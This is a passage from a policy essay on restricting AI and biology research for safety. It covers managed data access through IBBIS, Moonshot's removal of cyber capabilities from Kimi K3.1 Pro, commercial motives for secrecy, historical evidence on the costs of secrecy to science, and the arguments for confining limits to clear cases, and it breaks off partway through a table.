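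In late 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of known toxins that got past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the researchers borrowed a procedure from computer security. They told the suppliers and a few officials in confidence, worked with them to improve screening, and delayed public disclosure until the improvements were widely in use.

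The researchers posted a preprint in December 2024 with sensitive details removed. When they submitted the work to the journal *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of those details. In any field, reviewers can't check evidence that has been redacted. The version that *Science* published in October 2025 restored much of the information.

Redaction can also make a warning easier to dismiss. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Tessa Alexanian, one of the paper's authors, said that people working on safe biological design had found even the preprint more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biosecurity. Many of those earlier warnings contained little data, often because their authors feared creating an information hazard.

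To decide what to restore, the authors asked what someone might do with each piece of information and whether publishing it would change the risk. Alexanian said this test of marginal harm allowed them to publish more. They still withheld material that might make an attacker's work even slightly easier.

Bruce Wittmann, another author, said that the major screening systems had a first fix within a week or two, and that the team wrote its original paper within a month and expanded it within two months. The team then spent 18 months to two years working out what to publish and how. The suppliers already had their fixes, so the delay mostly affected other scientists, who had to wait to check the work or build on it. Wittmann hopes that other teams can now follow the example and move faster.

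### Managed access: who may apply and who decides

The authors deposited the remaining data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva where Alexanian is a technical lead. Researchers who want the material apply to IBBIS, stating their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request.

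The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to complete software, with the strictest conditions on the most hazardous. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty not to disclose what they receive.

Alexanian said the scheme should let most people in. An applicant needs a reason for wanting the data, and either an affiliation with a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. Anyone IBBIS turns down gets a list of the reasons and can reply to them.

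The authors gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme permanently, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides. Microsoft Research believes *Science* is the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for handling an information hazard. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) also uses the arrangement, withholding its supplementary data as a potential information hazard and directing researchers to IBBIS.

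The American advisory board had no scheme for vetted access when it reviewed the bird-flu papers in 2011. With such a scheme, a board can recommend publishing part of a paper and sharing the rest only with vetted users.

It also helps that the developer doesn't choose the users. OpenAI picked its own partners for GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* notes that auditors chosen this way may worry about losing early access if they share unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets access. IBBIS comes close to that, but it isn't wholly independent of the paper whose data it controls, because one of its staff is an author and its endowment for the scheme came from the project. A critic trying to disprove the paper would have to request the data from an organisation involved in it.

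Others have proposed similar systems for AI tools in biology. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose vetting users in three tiers, modelled on banks' "know your customer" checks against money laundering. They argue that filtering a model's inputs and outputs works poorly in biology, because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do, and that it is easier to judge the person asking. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, plans to tier access to its pandemic preparedness platform by how much harm the data or tools could do. Bloomfield and colleagues' Biosecurity Data Levels apply the same principle to training data.

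Vetting tends to favour people whom institutions already trust. Independent researchers and people at small laboratories in poor countries find it harder to show an affiliation than professors at famous universities do. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which draws on interviews with more than 20 experts, makes equitable access one of its two main principles, alongside matching controls to the tool's risk. IBBIS is willing to hear an explanation from people without an affiliation, which is a sensible start, but the fairness of this approach depends on how the committee treats them.

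There is also no agreement on which information to restrict. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, who also worked on the *Science* paper, told a National Academies workshop that the field needs "more formal norms" for deciding what is a significant information hazard. The team had received contradictory advice from experts. Some wanted nothing shared because an engineered pandemic could be so severe, while others thought nobody could build defences without the information.

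Managed access works best for material that a modest number of specialists need. It would be a poor way to distribute a general coding model with millions of users. It also can't ensure that a vetted scientist will be careful, and IBBIS relies on recipients to keep files safe once it has shared them.

### Removing a dangerous ability: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can't vet the people who download a model's published weights, but they can try to make the model less dangerous before publishing them.

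The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and announced in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* that the weights would follow by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and practice tasks, while trying to preserve general coding skills. The company said it wanted to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

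To measure the effect of the cuts, Moonshot trained a similar version without them and tested both on finding and exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
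| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3, probably because finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as writing the program, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. On a general coding test, the released model scored within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

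The moving-baseline problem arises again here, because whether Moonshot did enough depends on which model K3.1 Pro is compared with. The cuts made K3.1 Pro slightly worse at hacking than DeepSeek's open model, which it would otherwise have beaten, so Moonshot could reasonably claim that it hadn't extended the frontier of open models. But the model it released to the public could still solve more than twice as many hacking tasks as K3.

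The alteration may not last, because further training can restore some of what a developer left out, as happened with Evo 2 in biology. Anyone with K3.1 Pro's weights, enough hardware and suitable data can try. That takes skill and money, so the cuts probably hinder small-time criminals more than a professional team. The cuts also affect defenders, because a model that is worse at finding flaws is less useful to organisations inspecting their own software. Moonshot itself argues that open models help with such inspections, including those of old systems that get little attention.

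Outsiders can test the released model, but they need the uncut version to repeat the comparison. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American government evaluation of Moonshot's earlier model, K3, carried out when its weights were still due for release. Giving such evaluators both versions of K3.1 Pro would have shown them how much the cuts achieved.

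### Telling safety from other motives

A company can use each of these methods just as well to protect its profits or reputation. A delay preserves a lead over rivals, and redaction can remove an embarrassing result as easily as a hazardous one.

Google's review of "sensitive topics" is a well-documented example of the second. Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin described it in late 2020, using internal correspondence and interviews with researchers. Google already checked papers for trade secrets and similar problems, but it had begun asking researchers to also consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before studying certain subjects. There were dozens of these, including the oil industry, China, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

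In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. A senior manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems, which choose what people see online, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Their draft had raised concerns that these systems could promote disinformation and unfair results. The published version says instead that they can promote accurate information and fairness, and it drops all references to Google's products.

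Another paper showed that AI could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material. After Google's reviews, which involved more than 100 emails, the authors removed the passages on legal risk and Google published the rest. A safety review would instead have scrutinized anything that helped a reader extract people's personal data, and kept the warning that doing so might break the law.

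Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist at Google, said that blocking good research for reasons unrelated to its quality was becoming "a serious problem of censorship". Responding to the wider criticism, Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, said that Google supported research on AI ethics and was working to improve its review process. Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, so the company wasn't suppressing the subject altogether.

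Google DeepMind's restrictions on publishing in 2025 seem to have been about competition. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites a Financial Times report in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists said the laboratory had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for papers to protect its lead in AI. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian company Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would now be as willing to release a system as important as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Iris.ai builds AI for scientific research, so it has its own interest in DeepMind staying open.

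A company is entitled to keep trade secrets, as long as it doesn't present them as a safety measure. Many restrictions serve both commercial and safety purposes, and a useful test is whether the company would have imposed the same restriction if it had nothing to gain. Moonshot's cuts reduced coding ability only slightly, and they came about a week after China proposed export controls on AI tools for creating malware. These facts don't make the cuts less useful, but they make them weak evidence of how Moonshot would behave if safety required large sacrifices.

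To judge the motive for withholding work, an outsider would first need a written reason that says who might misuse it and which obstacle publication would remove for them. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-2 partly met this standard by naming the misuses it feared. A statement that only calls a paper "sensitive" or "strategic" gives none of this information.

The condition for ending a restriction also helps show whether its purpose is safety or commercial advantage. The protein-design researchers waited until DNA suppliers had better screening. A company protecting its lead would wait until its rivals caught up or its product was on sale. A fixed waiting period for every commercially valuable paper is hard to explain on safety grounds, since some dangers take a week to fix and others have no fix. OpenAI did poorly on this at first, because in February 2019 it didn't say what would persuade it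 to release the full model.

An outsider should also look at who gets access in the meantime. If a laboratory withholds details from qualified critics but sells the same capability to any customer, safety is probably not its main reason. The difference can have an innocent explanation, because a laboratory can monitor a hosted service and cut off customers who abuse it, but it should then be able to show that it does so.

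The best evidence of why a laboratory cut material from a paper is a comparison of the draft with the published version. Dave and Dastin could describe Google's motives so precisely because they had seen a draft and some of the correspondence. Most outsiders never see either, and publishing a hazardous draft to prove good faith would release the information the cuts were meant to withhold. A laboratory could instead show the draft, the final version and the reasons for each cut to an outside reviewer bound by confidentiality. The reviewer would need the right to say publicly, without edits by the laboratory, how many of the cuts had a safety reason.

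## What restrictions cost science

When a laboratory withholds research, for whatever reason, other scientists can't build on it or check it for mistakes. They may also be unable to study the danger that prompted the restriction, which hinders safety research. The loss is greater for poorer universities, which can't buy or rebuild the withheld work as richer ones sometimes can.

Researchers have measured the losses to science from restrictions mostly outside AI, in cases where a law or a war changed scientists' access abruptly enough to allow a comparison of research before and after. Some of these restrictions limited publication and others limited transfer. Some worked mainly by leading people to avoid work that no rule forbade.

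### Dangerous pathogens after 2001

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened the rules on "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins on an official list. Laboratories had to register before holding a listed agent, and the government screened everyone who would have access to it. The rules limited possession and transfer, but scientists could still publish what they found.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, counted papers on two listed agents, the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, and on an unlisted bacterium, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, for comparison. They then divided the number of papers on each by its research funding. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, gives the results, from which the last column is calculated.

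| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Dias and colleagues describe a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of research on listed agents. But the cost per paper also rose for *Klebsiella*, which is not a listed agent, so the rules can't explain the whole increase. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

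Even those figures may be too high. Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and had co-chaired the committee behind the original 1990s rules, points out that the comparison doesn't account for the type of research. Laboratory animals had become more expensive, and experiments on them in high-containment laboratories cost even more. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Funding for these pathogens rose sharply after 2001, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money may spend it less efficiently whatever the rules are.

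Dias and colleagues found that the field grew after 2002 despite the rules, with more papers a year, more researchers and more newcomers, although authors also left faster than they did in *Klebsiella* research. American scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues. Their foreign collaborations on anthrax shrank, but only in research that didn't involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. The rules applied least to that research, so some people may have been avoiding the subject altogether.

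In 2004 and 2005, about 40% of the select-agent researchers surveyed said they had used research funds for security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules were affecting their collaborations. But in a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate select agents.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

Wartime patent secrecy more closely resembles a limit on publication. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, estimates that the office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, or one for roughly every 25 patent applications. The inventions covered included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. In November 1945 the office cancelled nearly all the remaining orders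 at once.

Officials had picked out the important inventions for secrecy, so Gross couldn't measure its effect by simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones. The secret patents went on to receive more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year. The mass cancellation allowed a better test, because it meant that an invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. If secrecy discouraged follow-on work, the secret patents from early in the war should have done worse than the late ones, relative to ordinary patents of their own year.

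Among applicants with no contract from the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive any later citations than those from 1940. The difference came mainly from inventions that followed three or four years later, and then it faded. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was lost, but that inventors didn't permanently forget the secret work.

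Companies that received many orders also tended to stop patenting in the affected technologies. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. Patent records can't show whether these firms stopped inventing or just stopped applying for patents, but Gross thinks the pattern among small firms suggests less research.

Product catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont suggest that secrecy also kept inventions off the market. A typical edition included about 10% of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents. The 1944 and 1946 editions included almost none of the terms from secret patents, but by 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups.

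Some of Gross's results are encouraging for designers of narrow review systems. Officials reviewed but did not restrict about 19,000 patent applications, and Gross found no sign that the review delayed those patents or reduced their later citations. The damage seems to have come from secrecy, with little from review alone. But secrecy had no detectable effect on citations to patents from government research contractors, perhaps partly because contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. If so, managed access can preserve some of the follow-on work that a complete ban would lose.

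The orders were easier to impose than to lift. A recommendation from any one of four reviewing agencies was enough to make an invention secret, but all four had to agree before the office would release it, which could take two to six months. Officials tended to leave orders in place out of caution.

The secrecy seems to have worked. Gross tracked new technical words from the titles of secret patents and found that their use in books and in the text of other patents jumped only in 1945.

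These orders were much harsher than a request to leave a section out of a paper. The applicant couldn't get a patent while the order lasted and often couldn't sell the invention either, so the losses include the effects of lost income. The patent office began printing citations on patents only in 1947, so citation counts miss some of the earliest follow-on work. Gross got similar results without using citations, by tracing new words through later patent titles.

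### When countries stop exchanging research

The First World War cut scientists off from whole countries, whatever their subject. Journals arrived late, organisers cancelled international conferences, and Allied scientists continued to boycott their German and Austrian colleagues after the fighting ended. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures the effects using papers published in 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930 and lists of the world's university scientists.

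The share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. It's more likely that scientists hadn't seen the new papers than that they refused on principle to cite the enemy, since their citations to enemy research from before the war didn't fall in the same way.

To estimate the loss, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on leading research from the other camp with those who had relied on research from their own country. After 1914 the output of American biochemists, who had depended on foreign work, fell by about 30% relative to that of American biologists, who had depended on work done at home. Scientists who lost access to leading foreign research also produced fewer papers worthy of a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

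The war might have caused some of this, but the results were similar when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons, and when they compared only scientists in the same field and camp. They also found that scientists who depended on foreign research had not died at a higher rate than others.

Output fell most among scientists who lost access to the best research. Those who had relied on the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. The most productive scientists also lost far more, in absolute terms, than less productive ones.

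More recently, tensions between the United States and China have reduced research that no rule prohibited. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a series of investigations into foreign influence on American science. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) used the publication records of more than 113,000 scientists to compare American scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China to those whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere. After the investigations began, productivity declined among those with Chinese collaborators, and the decline was clearer when the study took citations into account.

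Interviews help explain why. According to *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China, scientists had become reluctant to start or continue collaborations with China, and so lost access to talented researchers, laboratories and equipment. The pandemic also began during the study period, and closed borders may have hurt work with China more than work with other countries.

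In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) used researchers' CVs and publications to study the wider effects of US–China tensions. They compared changes in outcomes for people exposed to the tensions with those for others over the same years. Ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes and 4% less likely to stay in the country after graduating. The productivity of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8–11%.

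Flynn and colleagues conclude that formal policy changes can't account for all of this, and they point to a chilling effect from perceived hostility. Their results don't measure the effect of a publication limit or a simple transfer limit, since many of the people affected could legally have carried on. The harm also fell heavily on one ethnic group, which a total count of lost papers would not show.

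Findings differ on China's own losses. Flynn and colleagues found no comparable fall in productivity among researchers based in China, but SCCEI reports that both countries published less than the rest of the world in the fields most affected by the NIH investigations. Both could be right, because the first result covers researchers in general and the second covers only those fields.

### What outsiders can't check in a closed AI model

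The restriction most AI researchers encounter is the closed model, which they can use online but can't download. Developers usually close models for commercial reasons, but closing them for safety would have the same effect on error-checking.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett et al., 2026) describes three problems with experiments on closed models.

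A developer can change or withdraw a model that researchers are studying. Between March and June 2023, the ability of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to tell whether a number was prime varied by up to 60%. OpenAI has since withdrawn the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the experiment on them.

Outside researchers also can't be sure what they are testing. A chat service may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. If the service gets a sum right, they can't tell whether the model or a calculator did the arithmetic.

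Finally, a closed model usually returns only text, so users can't see the probabilities it calculates for possible next words. Researchers can use these probabilities to test whether a model understands a situation. For example, if a camper without a pillow fills an old sweater with something, they can check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". Asking the model for its probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because its written answer may not match what it calculated. A doctor who wants to know how confident a model is in a diagnosis faces the same problem.

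How much these problems matter depends on what the researcher is trying to learn.

| Goal | Closed model | Model with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Show that an AI system can do something | Enough | Enough |
| Produce an answer that people can check, such as a proof | Enough | Enough |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version stays fixed | Enough |
| Compare two models | Only if researchers can also separate each model from its added tools | Enough |
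| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if the developer also supplies the missing information | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | Not enough | Sometimes, though researchers may need the training data or code |

Michaelov and colleagues make an argument about method, and they don't count how many published findings are wrong because of closed models. They accept that researchers sometimes have good reason to study a closed model. For example, anyone investigating how chatbots affect the public should study the chatbots the public uses.

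The case for reproducibility is strongest for claims about why a model behaves as it does. It is weaker for a simple comparison of two commercial services on a given day, which can help a buyer choose between them even if nobody can repeat it a year later.

A developer could solve much of the problem without publishing weights. It could let researchers choose an exact version of a model, keep old versions available for several years, and offer the model without hidden instructions or extra tools. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that both provides fixed versions and commits to keeping them available. A developer that withholds weights because criminals might misuse them still needs a separate reason for not taking these steps.

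Checking AI systems matters more as other sciences come to depend on them. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* warns that universities are finding it harder to examine, reproduce or dispute the results of systems they increasingly rely on. An error in a closed model that biologists use could end up in biology papers whose own data and code are open.

### Losing research on safety

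A restriction meant to make people safer can also obstruct work on defences. Morse reports that the microbiologists Casadevall and Relman thought the pathogen rules might hold back research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable to both attacks and natural epidemics. The fall in anthrax papers per dollar is consistent with that, but it doesn't show how many of the missing papers would have helped develop a vaccine or a treatment.

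Closed AI models hinder some kinds of safety research far more than others. To show that a chatbot will give dangerous advice, an outsider only needs to get it to do so once. To find out what inside the model produced the advice, researchers need to examine its internal calculations, which they can do with open weights but not through an ordinary chat service.

If developers withheld the weights of only their most dangerous models, independent researchers could still study the internal workings of weaker ones. But their findings might not apply to the withheld models, which are the ones researchers most need to understand.

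Managed access could reduce this loss. Michaelov and colleagues describe the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American service that lets researchers examine the internal states of open models running on its computers. A company could in principle offer vetted safety researchers something similar for a closed model while keeping the weights on its own machines. It would have to prevent users from reconstructing the model from what they saw.

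None of these studies estimates how much AI safety research has been lost through secrecy. This would be hard to count, because experiments that nobody could run don't result in papers.

### Which researchers lose access

Closed models can be the cheaper option for researchers with little money. Running a large open model requires powerful computers and some expertise, whereas many companies offer a hosted model at little or no cost. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority* notes that such tools could give poorer institutions abilities that only elite laboratories used to have, although users still need reliable electricity and internet, and most systems work best in English. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* put AI adoption above 50% of the population in some countries but probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

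The disadvantage is that researchers depend on the company. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, examined 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite any of 590 AI models. They used a language model to sort the papers by whether the researchers mentioned a model, used it as it was, or built on it. They also recorded who funded the work and whether the model's weights were open.

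Among papers from the Global South that used or built on a model, the share relying on one available only through a company's service rose from 0.4% in 2018–2022 to 10.0% in 2023–2025, the highest of any group. China, which the study counts separately, had a share of 3.0%. Researchers in the Global South are using AI more, but a growing share of that use depends on systems they can't inspect or run themselves.

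Most scientists still use open models, however. Across all countries, the model had open weights in 91.8% of the papers that used or built on one in 2023–2025, down from 95.8% in the earlier period. A rule against publishing the weights of powerful models would therefore affect far more researchers than today's closed models do. In poorer countries, many would have to choose between an older open model and a hosted one that its owner could change, withdraw or make more expensive.

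Funding may also affect which models scientists use. Papers with only public funding were 5.0 percentage points more likely to use open weights than papers with no identified funding. Papers that acknowledged free credits for a company's cloud services were 3.8 points less likely to use open weights, after adjusting for funding source, field and year. One possible reason is that scientists can spend credits only with the company that issued them, whereas they can run any open model on a donated computer.

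Trišović and Sivaloganathan describe these findings only as associations, because funders don't hand out money at random. The result for cloud credits shrinks to 1.1 points and loses statistical significance among papers with complete information on authors' countries. Computer science accounts for 80% of the sample, and the researchers could identify no funding for nearly half the papers. The study is better evidence of who depends on whom than of how much any particular restriction would harm science.

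### Why the costs can't simply be scaled down

None of these studies isolates the cost of narrowly restricting the publication of research for safety reasons. The pathogen rules had a similar purpose but restricted materials instead of papers. Wartime officials judged inventions one by one, but their orders also denied inventors patents and sales. De Rassenfosse and colleagues, whom Gross cites, use modern secrecy orders, which are much rarer, to argue for disclosing patents. But those orders are about national security, which only partly overlaps with preventing crime or accidents.

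The damage from restricting research may not shrink in proportion to the share of work restricted. If secrecy for one patent in 25 did a certain amount of damage, secrecy for one AI paper in 250 could do more or less than a tenth as much, for several reasons.

A narrow limit could harm science more than its size suggests because it would probably fall on unusually valuable work. The wartime officials chose inventions that other inventors later cited heavily, and the scientists who suffered most after 1914 were those who lost access to the top 1% of research. If reviewers withheld 1% of AI papers, and each would have led to five times as much later work as an average paper, the field could lose about 5% of its follow-on work.

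The loss could also be smaller than a proportional estimate. When one paper is missing and the rest of the field is open, researchers can often find another way to the same result. American biochemists were much less able to do this after they lost contact with a whole country's science. Some AI research would also have stayed secret anyway. If Google DeepMind is already withholding a paper to protect its lead, a safety restriction does no additional harm to science until the commercial reason no longer applies.

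The chilling effect of a restriction is especially hard to keep in proportion because it depends on what researchers fear as well as on what the rule covers. If a rule covers ten papers a year but nobody can tell which ten, hundreds of researchers might avoid the subject. A broader rule with a precise boundary could do less damage. This is a practical reason to require that the potential for harm be clear, apart from fairness to the researcher whose paper is at stake.

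The harm to science also depends on how long a restriction lasts. Secrecy orders on patent applications from 1940 and 1941 delayed the patents by about two and a half years on average. AI changes so quickly that a delay that long could make many results useless to anyone hoping to build on them. Holding a paper for three weeks while a company fixes a security flaw might do almost no harm.

Conferences and laboratories that review AI research could supply much of the missing evidence by keeping dated records of every paper they clear, delay or cut. Economists could then compare papers held back for a month with similar papers held back for a year, as Gross did with patents.

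## The argument for confining limits to clear cases

Restricting research can cost science a great deal, but a costly restriction may still be worth having. The full argument for the narrow-limits position has five premises:

1. Open research brings large benefits, including to safety and defence.
2. For most AI work, nobody can predict harmful use well enough to justify a limit.
3. Broad limits leak, because other people soon find the same result.
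4. Vague criteria invite people to use them for commercial or political ends.
5. People are likelier to obey a narrow rule than a broad one.

Whittlestone and Ovadya think most of the disagreement about restriction comes from specific beliefs about the risks, whether restriction works, and what future systems will require, though some people value openness so highly that they would reject any restriction on principle. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, for example, the researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that the decision was either futile or a way to create hype. The charge of futility concerns premise 3 and the charge of hype concerns premise 4, and evidence could change someone's mind about either.

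### Premise 1: open research brings large benefits

In July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face investigated an attack on its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first sent records of the attack to leading hosted models, but the providers' safety filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept passwords and attack data inside the company.

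This is one company's account, and a hosted service for vetted investigators might have worked just as well. But someone would have had to set up that service and vet Hugging Face before the attack.

Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims about safety. Tse and colleagues add that testers can attack an open model with the same tools a criminal would use, which is more realistic than probing a hosted one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists easier safety research as a benefit of open weights but warns that people can tamper with the models after release.

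The main objection is that even an unlikely catastrophe would outweigh all of these benefits if it were large enough. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) applies the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future technology could let people cause catastrophic destruction with widely available materials. The paper argues that if such a technology exists, open science becomes a danger to civilisation. In the worked calculation with a trillion-dollar loss, restriction was also the better choice at a probability of only 1%.

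A defender of narrow limits can accept this argument for a particular line of research, such as designing pathogens, if someone can describe how that research would lead to the catastrophe. The argument is much weaker against AI research in general, because people can imagine almost any powerful technology causing a catastrophe, and withholding research can also leave society without a defence.

The Montréal Declaration would restrict access only when misuse has "a high probability of occurrence", which would rule out restricting research because of a 1% chance that it leads to a pandemic. To deal with extreme losses, a rule confined to clear cases should require a clear route to harm but accept a lower probability of harm when the possible loss is greater.

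### Premise 2: nobody can predict most harmful uses

Researchers still disagree about the dangers of models that are already public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. The effects of a paper about a general training method are even harder to predict, because they depend on what other people build with it.

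Finished models are easier to judge than methods because evaluators can test them. UK AISI and CAISI evaluated Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights and found that it performed well below the latest leading models on preliminary hacking tests. The premise is therefore much stronger for methods than for models.

Even where reviewers can assess each paper accurately, many harmless papers may together create a dangerous capability. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives an example from nuclear weapons. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then pieced together the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was keeping nuclear policy in the hands of a security elite.

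AI capabilities can accumulate in a similar way. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point to DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, which showed how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data. The finding could not itself be used in an attack, but it may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models.

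Restricting every piece of research that might contribute to a danger would mean restricting most of the field. A reviewer can instead restrict the combination, which in the nuclear case means the magazine article and not the physics behind it. This only works if the person who combines the pieces submits the result for review. Someone could avoid review by combining them in private, perhaps with an AI system that can read thousands of papers. Narrow limits offer no good way to prevent this, and broad limits could do better only by covering an enormous amount of ordinary research.

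A danger may also become clear only after release. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, summarises an October 2026 report on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. In the report, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Publishing a fix slightly early was much safer when a skilled person needed days or weeks to work out the flaw behind it.

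Developers can respond by shortening the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it. They can change a practice like this once they discover the danger, but they can't recall a model's weights once released. Uncertainty is therefore a better reason for staged release when an artefact can't be withdrawn, even under a narrow rule.

### Premise 3: broad limits leak

Other developers catch up with the best AI models quickly. In 2024 Epoch AI put the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones, according to TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured the gap in hacking skills at 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026.

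The lower figure for GLM-5.2 comes from tests of separate skills, and the higher one from simulated attacks on whole networks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it ran fewer of those tests. Closed developers overtake each other even faster. Since February 2024, the median model has held first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

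Not everyone can run an open model, so Uren (2026) goes too far in concluding, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that restricting access to one company's model no longer matters much. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and a recommended setup uses 64 or more specialised chips, so a small-time criminal would have to rent access from someone who could cut it off.

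There is less evidence about how quickly researchers rediscover ideas. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) used a computer search to find papers that later researchers treated as near-equivalents, and checked 80 highly cited ones. Of these, 34 reported a discovery that someone else had made independently at about the same time. This confirms that simultaneous discovery happens in important research, but it doesn't show how often, because the search was designed to find such cases.

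AI may be making rediscovery faster. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), one mathematician describes presenting unfinished work to a visiting student, who later sent an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. Another says rival AI work has "killed" collaborators' papers. Some respondents now share less unfinished work, so faster rediscovery can make researchers more secretive even without a rule restricting publication.

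A restriction that leaks after six months can still be worthwhile if defenders use the six months. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a period in which selected defenders have a system before the public does. The period helps only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers get an equivalent system elsewhere and before the public release. The chance of that is

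*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)),

where *μ* is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, *λ* is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *τ* is the length of the head start in years. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so a *μ* of 0.5 means that defenders take two years on average.

| | Slow defenders, fast attackers | Faster defenders, slower attackers |
|---|---|---|
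| Defenders' average time to deploy | 2 years (*μ* = 0.5) | 5 months (*μ* = 2.5) |
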